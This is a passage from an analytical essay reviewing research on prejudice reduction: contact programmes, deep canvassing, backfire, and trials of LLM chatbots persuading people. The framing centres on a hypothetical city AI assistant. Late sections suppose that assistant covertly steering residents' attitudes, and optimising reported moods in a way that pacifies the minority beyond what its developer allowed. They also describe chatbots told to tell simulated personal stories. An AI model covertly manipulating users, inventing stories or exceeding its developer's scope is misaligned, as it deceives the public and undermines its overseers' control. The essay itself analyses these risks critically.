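
On the American thermometer, 0.08 SD is about 1.7 degrees. A resident who rates the minority at 40 is ten degrees below neutral, so 1.7 degrees would close 17% of that gap, slightly more than the seventh (14%) that the district needed. The comparison is crude because nobody knows how thermometer degrees convert into the hostility neighbours experience. Even so, the effect is close enough to the threshold that modest fading would take it below.

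A particular programme might do much better or worse than average. Lowe estimates that about three quarters of future contact programmes would help, with the effects of contact alone mostly falling between −0.2 and 0.35 SD. Allport's conditions are surprisingly little help in predicting which programmes will work, since in-person experiments that met all of them did no better than the rest.

The Norwegian army came very close to Allport's ideal. Researchers randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, where they lived and worked together for over a thousand hours under a single authority. Recruits who roomed with ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In *Rearranging the Desk Chairs*, Elwert, Keller and Kotsadam (2023) randomised the seating plans of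 2,395 pupils in 39 Hungarian schools. Sharing a desk with a pupil from another ethnic group for several hundred hours had no detectable effect on discrimination.

Some experiments have varied Allport's conditions directly, and their results give his theory more support. Lowe randomly assigned Indian men of different castes to play cricket on the same team or on opposing teams. Playing on the same team improved behaviour between castes, but playing against each other did not. Common goals seem to help, but they don't guarantee a large effect.

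### A more favourable review

Clochard (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *Reducing Prejudice*, finding an average effect of 0.29 SD across 209 results from 61 papers on face-to-face contact. Clochard also finds signs of publication bias and of researchers choosing analyses that happen to reach significance. The average remains clearly above zero after a correction for publication bias (0.24 SD) and after a deliberately pessimistic correction for selective analysis (0.17 SD).

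Clochard and Lowe disagree partly because they count different experiments. Clochard includes trials that nobody registered in advance, some from the 1970s. The registered trials in Clochard's review alone average 0.15 SD. The two reviews also count different results from the same experiments. Clochard uses the main outcomes each article reports, while Lowe uses only those the researchers committed in advance to reporting. For 13 studies in both Lowe's review and an earlier version of Clochard's, Clochard's method gives 0.12 SD and Lowe's gives 0.04 SD.

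Clochard's wider collection is better for studying where contact works, because it covers more kinds of people and programmes. But the features it records, such as the type of activity, the participants' age and the target of the prejudice, explain less than a third of the differences between results. Lowe's estimate is the better guide for someone planning a new programme, because a city that pays for mixed sports leagues can't choose its target outcome after seeing the results. A planner could reasonably expect an effect of around 0.1 SD, which may still be worthwhile. Lowe points out that a school system can rearrange seats for millions of children at almost no cost, so even 0.05 SD would justify the effort.

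### The people one meets and the whole group

Contact improves people's relations with the group members they meet more than it improves their view of the whole group. In experiments that measured both, Lowe found that the effect on views of the whole group was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller. The comparison depends on about half a dozen experiments of each kind, and Pettigrew and Tropp found no such gap in 2006. But the gap makes sense, because meeting one pleasant member of a large group is weak evidence about the rest.

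Suppose a resident rates the minority at 40 degrees, and gives that opinion as much weight as if it were the average of his ratings of 20 members he had met. He then gets to know one member and rates her at 80. If he simply averages her rating with the other 20, his rating of the group rises to (20 × 40 + 80) ÷ 21, or 41.9. If he had met six such people, it would have risen to about 49.

People who like one member of a disliked group may treat that person as an exception and keep their opinion of the group, which psychologists call subtyping. Lowe and three colleagues tested whether meeting more people prevents this. They randomly assigned Hindus in India to work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one Muslim created stronger social and economic ties, but only working with several changed what the Hindus believed about Muslims in general.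 Neither arrangement changed how they behaved towards Muslims in general.

Some of the gap comes from the measurements themselves. A count of a participant's friends in the other group can include the team-mates whom the programme supplied. Those friendships benefit the team-mates but not the rest of their group. To reach all 6,000 hostile residents in the district, each of the 100 minority members would have to befriend 60 of them. Contact will therefore change a city slowly unless residents' goodwill spreads from the people they meet to those they never meet.

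### Ten minutes on a doorstep

A conversation about a group can reach people who never meet its members. In deep canvassing, a canvasser and a voter have a non-judgemental conversation in which both share personal stories about an issue. These conversations typically last ten minutes, longer than in ordinary canvassing.

The best-known trial took place in Miami. The county had banned discrimination against transgender people in jobs, housing and public accommodations in late 2014. Two LGBT organisations, one from Los Angeles and one local, feared a backlash and sent canvassers door to door to talk to voters, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, turned the campaign into an experiment. Fifty-six canvassers spoke to 501 voters. They talked to some, chosen at random, about transgender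 people and encouraged them to see things from a transgender person's point of view, and talked to the others about recycling.

The voters later answered online surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit, which made it harder for them to guess what anyone wanted to hear. Those who had talked about transgender people were more tolerant by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the difference was still there three months later. Few experiments in the field have found an effect this large after that long.

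Readers had reason to be wary of such a result because *Science* had retracted an earlier canvassing study by LaCour and Green in May 2015. LaCour denied the accusations against the study but could not produce the original data. Broockman and Kalla had helped uncover the problems, according to The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people?* (2016), and they published the plans and data for their own trial.

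They then repeated the method in three more experiments, on attitudes to transgender people and to undocumented immigrants. It worked again, but the effects were about half as large, roughly 0.15 to 0.2 SD. First results often shrink when studies are repeated, for the same reason that small trials inflate averages. These effects are still about twice what Lowe found for contact.

The later experiments also tested which parts of the conversation matter. In one of them, canvassers who offered arguments without exchanging stories did not change voters' attitudes. Paluck and colleagues note that when canvassers both tell a story and ask the voter to imagine another person's position, the combined effect does not seem to equal the sum of the separate effects, so a longer script isn't necessarily more effective.

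The canvasser's identity mattered little. Because the organisers randomised which voters met a transgender canvasser, Lowe could use the published data to compare the effect of the conversation with the effect of meeting a member of the group. Meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up in Miami. In the other comparisons, the canvasser's identity made no difference, or a very slight negative difference when the canvasser was an immigrant. If the method works without a member of the group, it may also work without a human, and researchers have since tried it with chatbots.

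In a trial with young people in Lebanon, talking about the other group also worked better than simply mixing with it. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) compared lessons in empathy with classes that brought Lebanese and Syrian participants together. The empathy lessons modestly reduced prejudice and raised support for inclusive policies, without the negative effects that mixed classes had on Lebanese participants' behaviour. The participants' parents showed no sign of adopting their children's new attitudes.

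Deep canvassing has limits as a model for a whole city. The trial included only people willing to talk to a stranger at the door, and it measured outcomes mostly through surveys. The method also takes a lot of labour. Each canvasser in Miami spoke to about nine voters, so the district would need around 670 canvassers to visit its 6,000 hostile residents at the same rate.

### Gains that fade

If a change wears off, the assistant has to persuade people again. In the district, removing 17% of the hostility would raise total happiness by 1,190 units. If persuasion lowers each person's happiness by a tenth of a unit, as in the earlier example, each round of talks with 6,000 residents lowers the total by 600 units. Two rounds would lower it by 1,200 units, which is more than the gain.

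Some effects fade quickly. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested brief exercises meant to change implicit racial preferences. Psychologists infer these automatic associations from how fast people respond, typically by timing how quickly they sort faces of different races together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Paluck and colleagues, who cite the results as rare evidence on durability, report that none of the gains lasted for days and some faded within hours.

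That finding is strong evidence against quick exercises for implicit bias, but weaker evidence about the attitudes people express openly. Paluck and colleagues found 34 experiments that measured both, and the effects on the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.02). A brief change in reaction times on implicit-bias tests could therefore accompany a lasting change in stated opinions, or no change.

Other effects take longer to fade. Kevin Munger used automated Twitter accounts to reproach white men who were harassing others with a racist slur. When the accounts appeared to belong to white users with many followers, the reproaches reduced the harassment immediately, but the effect declined over the next two months. In another Norwegian boot-camp experiment, men whom the army assigned to live with women became more egalitarian, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

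Chang and colleagues (2019) ran by far the largest trial of diversity training. They tested an hour-long online course at a multinational company, then tracked employees' behaviour, including whom they nominated for awards and whom they volunteered to mentor over coffee. According to Paluck and colleagues, the main changes in behaviour came from women and members of minorities rather than from white men. A programme that hardly affects the dominant group's behaviour is not much use to an assistant meant to reduce prejudice in the majority. In-person training, which the trial did not test, might do better.

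Clochard finds no sign that the effects of contact weaken with time, which is the most encouraging evidence on durability. Of the 209 results, researchers collected 117 during the programme or immediately afterwards, 48 within a month and 44 later, and the later ones were no smaller. But Clochard warns that researchers may follow up months later mainly when their first results were good. The later results also come largely from different programmes than the earlier ones, so the comparison does not show how a single programme's effect changes over time.

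### What makes a change last?

Length of exposure doesn't explain the difference. Deep canvassers spend about ten minutes with each voter, hardly longer than a light-touch exercise, yet the effects lasted at least three months. In Afghanistan, local people spent over three hundred hours learning job skills alongside migrants, but their attitudes to migrants had not changed soon after the course or eight months later.

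Broockman and Kalla suggest that deep canvassing's effects last because canvassers get voters to think hard about their own attitudes, whereas people in a contact programme may only absorb impressions passively. This is plausible and fits an older belief among psychologists that attitudes last longer when people work them out for themselves, but it remains mostly conjecture. The trial in which arguments alone failed shows that stories help to change attitudes. It can't show what makes the change last, because the arguments produced no initial change whose duration could be compared. Comparing deep canvassing with the exercises that Lai and colleagues tested doesn't settle the question either, because the canvassers succeeded in changing survey answers, while the exercises failed on a different measure, reaction times.

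Lasting relationships may also help changes in attitude persist. Lowe and colleagues ran two-week camps for Hindu and Muslim boys in West Bengal, and the friendships the boys made across religious lines had fully survived a year later. Friends keep giving each other reasons to think well of one another, which a single conversation can't do. But the Norwegian men had lived with their female room-mates for eight weeks, and their new attitudes did not last.

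The best evidence about durability comes from a Mexican experiment by Kenneth Greene and colleagues, because it randomly varied a feature of the contact and measured the results more than once. Supporters of rival parties spent ten minutes together online, answering trivia questions and discussing what their fellow citizens value. The researchers told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards a shared reward, and told others that only one partner's answers would count. Both kinds of pair were more tolerant straight afterwards, but only the equal partners were still more tolerant later. Nobody has shown that equal standing has the same effect between ethnic groups. If it does, a private chat with an AI assistant could not easily reproduce it, because the assistant would have to introduce the resident to an equal partner from the minority.

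## When do attempts to reduce prejudice backfire?

A programme whose effects fade leaves the city roughly where it started, minus what it spent. Some programmes leave it worse off, and people use "backfire" for several kinds of damage. A resident may become more hostile to the minority. He may feel the same about the minority but resent whoever tried to change his mind. Or he may become friendlier, and the minority may lose something as a result.

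### Pressure and reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom are motivated to get it back, which he called reactance. A resident told not to dislike his neighbours may dislike them more, to prove that he still can. Praising a group might provoke the same response. Brauer (2012) argues that a message that says every member of a group has only good qualities is obviously untrue, so people may see it as a blatant attempt to influence them. Few would object to hearing that some members have good qualities and some don't.

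The best-known evidence that pressure increases prejudice comes from *Ironic Effects of Anti-Prejudice Messages* (Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht, 2011), which randomly assigned 103 non-Black students in Toronto to three groups. One group read a brochure urging them to combat prejudice and comply with social norms against it. Another read a brochure that stressed choice and explained why being unprejudiced is worthwhile. The control group read only an introduction to what prejudice is. On a questionnaire about Black people, students who had read the first brochure scored about 0.5 SD more prejudiced than the control group, and those who had read the second scored about 0.9 SD less prejudiced.

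A second experiment, with 109 students, disguised the message as a survey. Some students agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I value diversity" and wrote about why being unprejudiced was enjoyable and important to them. Others responded to statements such as "Prejudiced people are not well liked" and wrote about obligation and social expectations. Compared with a neutral survey, the version about obligation raised prejudice by about 0.7 SD on a questionnaire and about 0.5 SD on a reaction-time test. The version about personal reasons lowered prejudice on both measures.

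These effects are suspiciously large for a brochure or a short survey. With about 35 students in each group, a difference had to reach roughly 0.48 SD to be statistically significant, and two of the three backfire results only just did. In *When Good Intentions Alienate*, Michael Inzlicht (2025) now calls the results provisional and says that the samples were small and that, as far as he knows, nobody has replicated the work. He also recalls expecting the controlling brochure to reduce prejudice somewhat, whereas the 2011 article reports that the team predicted an increase. He may be misremembering after 14 years, but a public record of the hypotheses would have shown which account is right.

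The explanation is also uncertain. Legault and her colleagues attribute the increase to reactance, but they did not measure reactance. In the first experiment, students who read the controlling brochure had almost the same reasons for avoiding prejudice as students in the control group.

*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* tested the same theory on a far larger sample, comparing controlling messages with ones that supported autonomy among 25,718 people. The wording made no meaningful difference to how much people wanted to keep their distance for their own reasons. Pressure might still matter more for prejudice, where people feel accused. But *I won't listen if I think we're losing our way* tested messages against anti-Muslim prejudice and found that people with strongly authoritarian views did not change in either direction.

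It is easier to believe that people resent the attempt. Inzlicht cites the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev, who report that people often react to compulsory diversity programmes with anger and resistance. A resident who resents a lecture about his neighbours may also stop listening when the assistant tells him to see a doctor, and a thermometer rating of the minority would not show that harm. Worse, Legault and colleagues suggest that people might direct their anger at the stigmatised group because they see it as the source of the pressure.

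### Facts and arguments

An assistant that avoided pressure could still offer facts and arguments, but for several years many people believed that these backfire too, largely because of a 2010 article by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students mock news stories in which a politician made a dubious claim, and added a correction to some of the stories. In two of five experiments, the correction strengthened belief in the claim among the students most inclined to accept it. Many readers concluded that corrections generally backfire.

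Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found that none backfired. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, agrees that such effects are "extremely rare in practice" and thinks false beliefs survive mainly because corrections wear off or never reach the people who need them. For example, more Americans believed that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level.

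In three experiments, Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found little evidence of backlash in either beliefs about facts or attitudes, though attitudes might be more sensitive. They showed 2,122 Americans evidence for or against gun control soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, showed 1,169 people videos about the minimum wage, and gave 686 people research findings on whether the death penalty deters crime. (These counts include small corrections from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which leaves the conclusions unchanged.) They estimated effects separately for people who already agreed and people who already disagreed. Of the 24 estimates, 23 ran in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant.

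Guess and Coppock cite an exception, an experiment in which correcting a vaccine myth made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate. A later experiment found the same. Similarly, a resident could accept accurate burglary figures and still become less willing to rent a flat to members of the minority.

None of these experiments concerned prejudice, but a study of gay rights comes closer. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash as a sharp and lasting turn in opinion against a group or policy after some event threatens the status quo. Lawyers and judges had warned of such a shift if courts legalised same-sex marriage. The team recruited 2,402 people online (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, 2016). Participants read either an invented news story in which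 a court or legislature had legalised same-sex marriage, or a story about a gay pride parade or gun control. The stories about gay people did not make participants colder toward gay people or more opposed to same-sex marriage. This was also true of evangelical Christians and people who favour social hierarchy, the groups that seemed most likely to react badly.

In June 2013 the US Supreme Court extended gay rights in two rulings on the same day. The team surveyed a new sample in the following days and again found no backlash. A survey taken so soon would miss a reaction that took months to build, but the team also found no backlash in larger surveys. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) attributes the opposition that journalists reported to mobilised elites rather than to a change in public opinion. In the city, a few organised opponents could make a lot of trouble for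 the minority even if the average resident had grown friendlier.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the assistant talks with 1,000 residents about the minority, and half of them end up feeling 8 degrees warmer toward it and half 8 degrees colder. The average would not change, so a trial would show no effect, even though the talks had made 500 people more hostile.

Guess and Coppock set out the difficulty formally. For each resident *i*, let Y(talk) be his rating of the minority if he talks with the assistant and Y(none) his rating if he doesn't. The effect on him is

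τᵢ = Yᵢ(talk) − Yᵢ(none),

and the talk has backfired on him if τᵢ is negative. Nobody can observe both ratings for the same person, so a trial can only estimate the average of τ across a group. A negative average is evidence that the talk backfired on somebody, but a zero or positive average cannot prove that it backfired on nobody.

Researchers can look for hidden backfire by recording attitudes beforehand and estimating the effect separately for hostile and friendly residents. This would show whether hostile residents became more hostile while friendly ones became friendlier. Guess and Coppock made this comparison, then divided people by party, ideology and strength of opinion, and found no group that moved the wrong way. They also used a statistical model to predict the effect on each individual. In the original article, the model predicted that favourable information would move 93% of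 people in the intended direction. The share was at least 97.7% in the repeat analysis reported in the errata. Such predictions can still miss backfire that depends on an unmeasured trait.

The spread of the ratings gives another clue. If the 8-degree moves had nothing to do with where residents started, the SD would rise from 21.2 to

√(21.2² + 8²) ≈ 22.7.

With 1,000 people in each group, chance would typically shift the gap between the two standard deviations by about 0.7 degrees, so a rise of 1.5 is barely detectable. With 100 in each group, it would be indistinguishable from chance. Even a detectable rise would be ambiguous, because the spread also widens when everyone warms by different amounts. If friendly residents cooled while hostile ones warmed, the spread could shrink.

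In the gun-control experiment, the spread of responses did not change. It grew among some people who watched minimum-wage videos from opposing sides, though every group's average moved in the direction of the information. Most trials of prejudice reduction are too small to test for a change in spread, so their averages are weak evidence that nobody became more hostile.

### Strangers on the platform

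An assistant could also provoke hostility without arguing for anything, for instance by sending majority residents to cafés where they see minority residents but never talk to them. The political scientist Ryan Enos tested something similar on commuters, as Green describes in *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters*. Enos chose nine railway stations in mostly white suburbs of Boston. At each one he picked two rush-hour trains close together in time and randomly chose one. For ten working days, a pair of native Spanish speakers waited on the platform for that train. The pair did not know the experiment's purpose, and Enos did not tell them whether to speak to anyone.

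Commuters who shared the platform with them became more likely to want less immigration and less likely to think that illegal immigrants without criminal records should be allowed to stay. The effect was stronger among people who waited on the platform than among all commuters, some of whom waited in their cars. Enos surveyed half the commuters after three days and the other half after ten. The reaction was weaker but still present at ten days. He thinks people were getting used to the newcomers, and *Testing exclusionary attitudes toward immigrants*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that he concluded longer contact could reduce the hostility.

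The experiment compared only nine pairs of trains and ended after two weeks, so it can't show whether the hostility would have vanished. But it makes a real, temporary backfire plausible, especially when people see strangers and never meet them. Contact in which people do meet rarely backfires. Of the 209 effects in Clochard's review of contact, which includes Enos's trial, 8 were significantly negative. If contact had no effect, chance alone would produce about 5, though some negative results may be missing because of publication bias.

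### Friendlier relations and fewer protests

Contact can also harm the minority's interests even when it goes well. Minority members who come to like the majority may start to see them as fair. They may then expect fair treatment without having to demand it, notice less injustice, and become less willing to protest, strike or sue.

Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) tested part of this sequence in *The Irony of Harmony*. They gave one group more power than another, then had the two groups discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker group expected fairer treatment after discussing what they had in common, but the stronger group treated them less fairly than they expected. The team also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those who had more positive contact with Jews liked them better and were more likely to see them as fair, and those who saw them as fair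 were less supportive of social change.

*Let Them Eat Harmony* argues more broadly that psychologists have concentrated on reducing advantaged groups' dislike of others and have neglected how harmony affects disadvantaged groups. John Dixon and colleagues extended this criticism in a 2012 article, *Beyond Prejudice*, by questioning whether getting people to like one another is the solution to inequality. They argue that disadvantaged groups have often won better treatment through collective action, which depends on their seeing an injustice and being angry about it.

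Much of the evidence is correlational, however. Minority members who seldom meet hostility will have more pleasant contact and also less to protest about, so the contact itself may not be why they protest less. Contact may also win allies. In a 2020 analysis of 12,997 people in 69 countries, Tabea Hässler and colleagues found that disadvantaged people with more contact tended to support social change less, but advantaged people with more contact tended to support it more. In both groups, those with more contact were more willing to work together for change. The size of these associations, and sometimes their direction, depended on how the team measured contact and support.

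The topic of conversation also seems to matter, since Saguy's participants formed higher expectations after discussing similarities than after discussing differences. An assistant could introduce neighbours to one another and still talk frankly about who pays higher rents, but it is doubtful that an aggregate happiness objective would lead it to do so.

Suppose landlords in the district overcharge minority tenants, which lowers the happiness of each of the 100 minority members by 5 units a year. The tenants campaign against it and would win after five years, but until then the anger and effort reduce each member's happiness by another 2 units a year. If warmer relations lead them to drop the campaign, total happiness is 200 units a year higher for five years, then 500 units a year lower because the overcharging continues. The 1,000-unit gain is gone by the end of the seventh year, and the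 net loss grows after that.

An assistant that could foresee the campaign's success would favor continuing it. But an assistant that learns from residents' reported moods would see the 200 units immediately and treat them as evidence that its work is succeeding. If the campaign never succeeds, nobody can report the happiness that success would have brought. The assistant might then teach the minority not to mind, even though its developer had told it to work only on the majority.

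### When people discover a hidden attempt

Hidden steering should not provoke reactance while it stays hidden, because people can't defy pressure they haven't noticed. Discovering it can make them angry, as it did in 2025 when users of a Reddit forum learned that researchers had secretly posted AI-written arguments there. The experiments on backfire described above do not show whether anger at a persuader leads to hostility toward the group the persuader was trying to help. Legault and colleagues disguised one of their messages as a survey, and Enos's commuters presumably did not know that he was paying the Spanish speakers, but neither study reports any attitudes measured after participants found out.

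A trial could test this by steering consenting participants at unannounced times, telling a random half afterwards, and measuring how both halves felt about the minority and the assistant. Until there is a good estimate, a planner can still work out how bad the reaction would have to be for hidden steering to do more harm than good to attitudes. Suppose the steering warms residents by 1.7 degrees, as the average contact programme does, and discovery would turn that gain into a loss. The loss would have to exceed about 15 degrees if the chance of discovery were one in ten, but only 1.7 degrees if the chance were even. Users noticed Grok's crude instructions within a day, and the city assistant's steering would have to go unnoticed by most of a million people for years.

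## Can conversations with an AI reduce prejudice?

The city's assistant could avoid the risk of discovery by talking openly with residents about the minority. Researchers have been testing such conversations since 2024, though they have not always told participants the aim beforehand. In most of the trials, participants became a little friendlier toward the group discussed, or at least more willing to help it, but the gains were usually smaller when researchers followed up.

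### How the trials work

Participants usually begin by answering questions about a group, often with a feeling thermometer. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, or to a comparison group. The model has written instructions that give it a goal, such as raising support for the group, and explain how to pursue it. The participant and the model exchange typed messages for several minutes, and then the participant answers the questions again. Some teams repeat the questions days or weeks later.

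In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o talk with Americans about transgender rights. They instructed it to act as an expert persuader and follow a sequence of steps borrowed from deep canvassing: draw out the participant's values, affirm them, tell stories, link the values to transgender rights and suggest something the participant could do. Each conversation lasted about six exchanges.

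At the start of one conversation that the team reproduces, the participant refused to recognise people as transgender but could live with them. When the model asked whether the participant knew anyone transgender, the participant mentioned knowing a few and having grown comfortable with them. The model built on that and appealed to fairness. By the end, the participant supported letting transgender people use the bathrooms that match their gender identity and was interested in contacting lawmakers. The team picked this exchange as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how a typical conversation went.

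The comparison group in Crabtree's trial had no conversation, so some of the effect might come from spending time with a polite chatbot. To account for this, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had their comparison group talk with the AI about smartphones in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited Americans who believed at least one of six conspiracy theories about Jews and instructed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to talk some of them out of it. One comparison group chatted with the AI about working from home. The other only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. If people were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, that statement should have changed their answers too.

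Two other teams compared different kinds of conversation. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, tested four kinds in Britain and Kenya and found that role-play worked best. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, tested whether GPT-4o could lead white Americans to see immigrants from Latin America as fellow Americans. All five teams preregistered their trials.

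| Trial and group discussed | People | Comparison group | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues: transgender people | 2,877 | No conversation | Support up 0.09 to 0.29 SD; 4 to 5 degrees warmer | One week: 2 to 4 degrees warmer, mostly within chance |
| Costello and colleagues: undocumented immigrants | 1,108 | AI chat about smartphones | Prejudice down 0.12 SD | Five weeks: prejudice 2.6 points lower out of 100 |
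| Rabb and colleagues: Jews | 1,224 | AI chat about working from home, or a bare warning | Conspiracy belief down 13 points; no overall change in favourability | Five to six weeks: about half the change in belief remained |
| Bashardoust and colleagues: refugees, Britain (role-play) | 554 | AI chat about cats and dogs | Support up 9.7 points | Not measured |
| Bashardoust and colleagues: refugees, Kenya (role-play) | 250 | AI chat about cats and dogs | Support up 12.6 points | Not measured |
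| Bashardoust and colleagues: refugees, second British study (role-play) | 554 | AI chat about cats and dogs | Support up 7.7 points | Two weeks: up 5.9 points, within chance |
| Jeboda and colleagues: immigrants from Latin America | 658 | AI chat about technology | 0.3 SD less inclined to see them as a separate group | Not measured |

### The people who left

Crabtree's participants rated transgender people about 4 degrees warmer after the conversation, or 5 degrees without adjusting for how they felt beforehand. Their agreement with statements about transgender rights rose by about 0.1 SD. Their stated willingness to sign a petition, share messages or raise the subject with friends rose more, by 0.23 to 0.28 SD.

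But 12.2% of the people assigned to the conversation dropped out before the end of the survey, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the most hostile people quit because they disliked a chatbot arguing for transgender rights, those who remained would look friendlier than the control group even if the conversation had changed no one's attitudes. The team reweighted the data to adjust for the traits they had measured, including earlier feelings toward transgender people, and the results barely changed.

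Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, so the team also calculated a worst case. It in effect removes the coldest 11% or so of the control group, to match the people who might have left the treatment group. The thermometer effect then falls to −2 degrees, and only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero, at 0.07 SD. It's unlikely that every dropout was so hostile, but the true effect could easily be smaller than 4 degrees.

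Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, had the same difficulty with participants leaving. They tested a simpler program that detected what people were talking about and sent them prewritten messages. The program reduced prejudice against transgender people once the team adjusted for who had left, but the range of possible effects under less favourable assumptions included zero.

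Jeboda and colleagues made their groups less comparable by excluding people who misidentified what the chatbot had mainly talked about. This removed 2% of the control group but 35% of those who had heard about a shared American identity. Those who remained in the latter group may have been more attentive, or more receptive to the message.

The canvassing trial by Costello and colleagues is probably the best guide to what to expect. It reduced prejudice by 0.12 SD, somewhat more than the average contact programme (0.08 SD). The two figures come from different groups and different questions, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the immediate effect of a conversation with an AI seems to be roughly the same size as that of an in-person contact programme.

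### Facts, stories and role-play

In Rabb's trial, facts changed participants' beliefs much more than their feelings. Confidence in their conspiracy theory fell by 13.1 points out of 100 relative to participants who chatted about working from home. The warning alone accounts for only about 4 of those points, so most of the effect came from the conversation. A chatbot has an advantage over a leaflet here because participants gave such varied reasons for their beliefs. For the version of the "Great Replacement" theory in which Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% of the supporting claims were made by only one participant each.

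Yet the same conversations raised favourability toward Jews by only 1 point on average, which could be due to chance. Among the 266 participants who started out unfavourable, it rose by 7.3 points. That implies an average change of about −0.8 points among the other 958, which could also be due to chance. Rabb and colleagues had planned to check whether the effect depended on people's initial feelings, which makes the result more credible, but 266 people across three groups is a small sample. If the result holds up, it is encouraging for the city, because the hostile residents' attitudes are the ones that cause harm.

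Correcting falsehoods about refugees was less effective. In the first British study, Bashardoust and colleagues found that corrections raised support for refugees by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance, but in Kenya they raised it by 6.9 points. Evidence can rebut a conspiracy theory's specific accusation against a group, but someone who simply feels uneasy about newcomers may not hold a specific belief that evidence could rebut.

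Stories seem to change feelings more than facts do. Costello and colleagues used a language model to analyse their transcripts and found that attitude change was best predicted by a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. The team did not assign these sequences at random, and people who admit their inexperience may be easier to persuade anyway. But the pattern fits the doorstep trial in which arguments without stories failed.

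Unlike a canvasser, a chatbot has no life of its own from which to tell true stories. The instructions in Crabtree's trial called for simulated personal stories. An invented story might work just as well, but an honest assistant couldn't use it.

Role-play had the largest effects in the refugee studies. Over twelve rounds, the model took participants through scenes such as leaving home and arriving at a border, and asked what they were thinking and feeling. In the first British study, their support for refugees rose by 9.7 points, compared with 3.6 for a conversation designed to evoke empathy and 2.9 for an interview in which people explored their own views. Role-play lasted twice as long as the other conversations about refugees, but it still raised support after the team adjusted for the time spent. Its advantage over a written flyer was 7.5 points.

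None of the conversations detectably changed how warm or trustworthy participants thought refugees were, but participants' willingness to help and their support for refugee policies did change. If the aim is to make refugees happier, this might be more useful than a change in attitudes to refugees as a group. It might also reflect a short-lived wish to help, since participants reported it minutes after imagining themselves at a border.

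The evidence for appealing to people's own moral values is weaker. Crabtree's participants answered questions about how much they cared about suffering, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the model was supposed to tailor its arguments to their answers. Instead, it led with fairness in about nine out of ten conversations. Its two main themes matched the participant's two main values in 36% of conversations, and neither theme matched in 16%. Participants with a complete match gained about 5 degrees more than those with no match, but the difference had disappeared a week later. Without a comparison group that heard generic arguments, it is impossible to tell whether matching caused the difference. The participants who most valued purity, loyalty or authority changed their views on transgender rights least, although tailoring should have worked best on them.

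Jeboda and colleagues tested a chatbot that appealed to shared identity. One version stressed that immigrants and other Americans belong to one society, and another presented being both American and Latin American as an asset. Both made participants less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group. Participants who used the first version also reported being 0.24 SD more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, but the overall difference among the four groups was not significant.

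Participants could leave an email address for three organisations that help immigrants, but few did. The average was 0.3 sign-ups per person in both shared-identity groups and in the control group. Loosening the boundary between "us" and "them" had no visible effect on the only action participants could take on the spot.

### After a week or a month

Only 1,155 of Crabtree's 2,877 participants answered the survey a week later. In the team's most cautious analysis, the gain in warmth had fallen from 3.9 degrees to 1.7, and the gain in willingness to act from 0.23 SD to 0.04. The estimate for views on transgender rights stayed at 0.09 SD, but with so few people left it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Warmth and willingness to act therefore probably faded, but the trial was too small to show whether views on rights did.

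A gain of 1.7 degrees matches what the average contact programme achieves and would just clear the threshold of a seventh that the imaginary district needed. But the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 0.7 degrees, which would mean the assistant had made attitudes in the city slightly worse, to a gain of 4.7.

Costello's canvassing trial has more encouraging results, though versions of the paper differ on how much of the effect lasted. Prejudice was still 2.56 points lower after five weeks, during the 2024 American election. If scores varied about as much as thermometer ratings usually do, the initial effect of 0.12 SD was also around 2.5 points, so none of it had faded. But an earlier version, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that only 30–40% of the effect remained. Presumably the team changed how it calculated the follow-up result. Anyone planning a programme should use the lower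 figure, 0.04 or 0.05 SD.

Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half the change in conspiracy belief remained after five to six weeks, along with about half the gain in favourability among people who had been unfavourable to Jews. They based these estimates on whether the people who changed most at first were still the most changed later. When they instead compared the randomly assigned groups, the effect on belief was still significant, but the effect on favourability was not.

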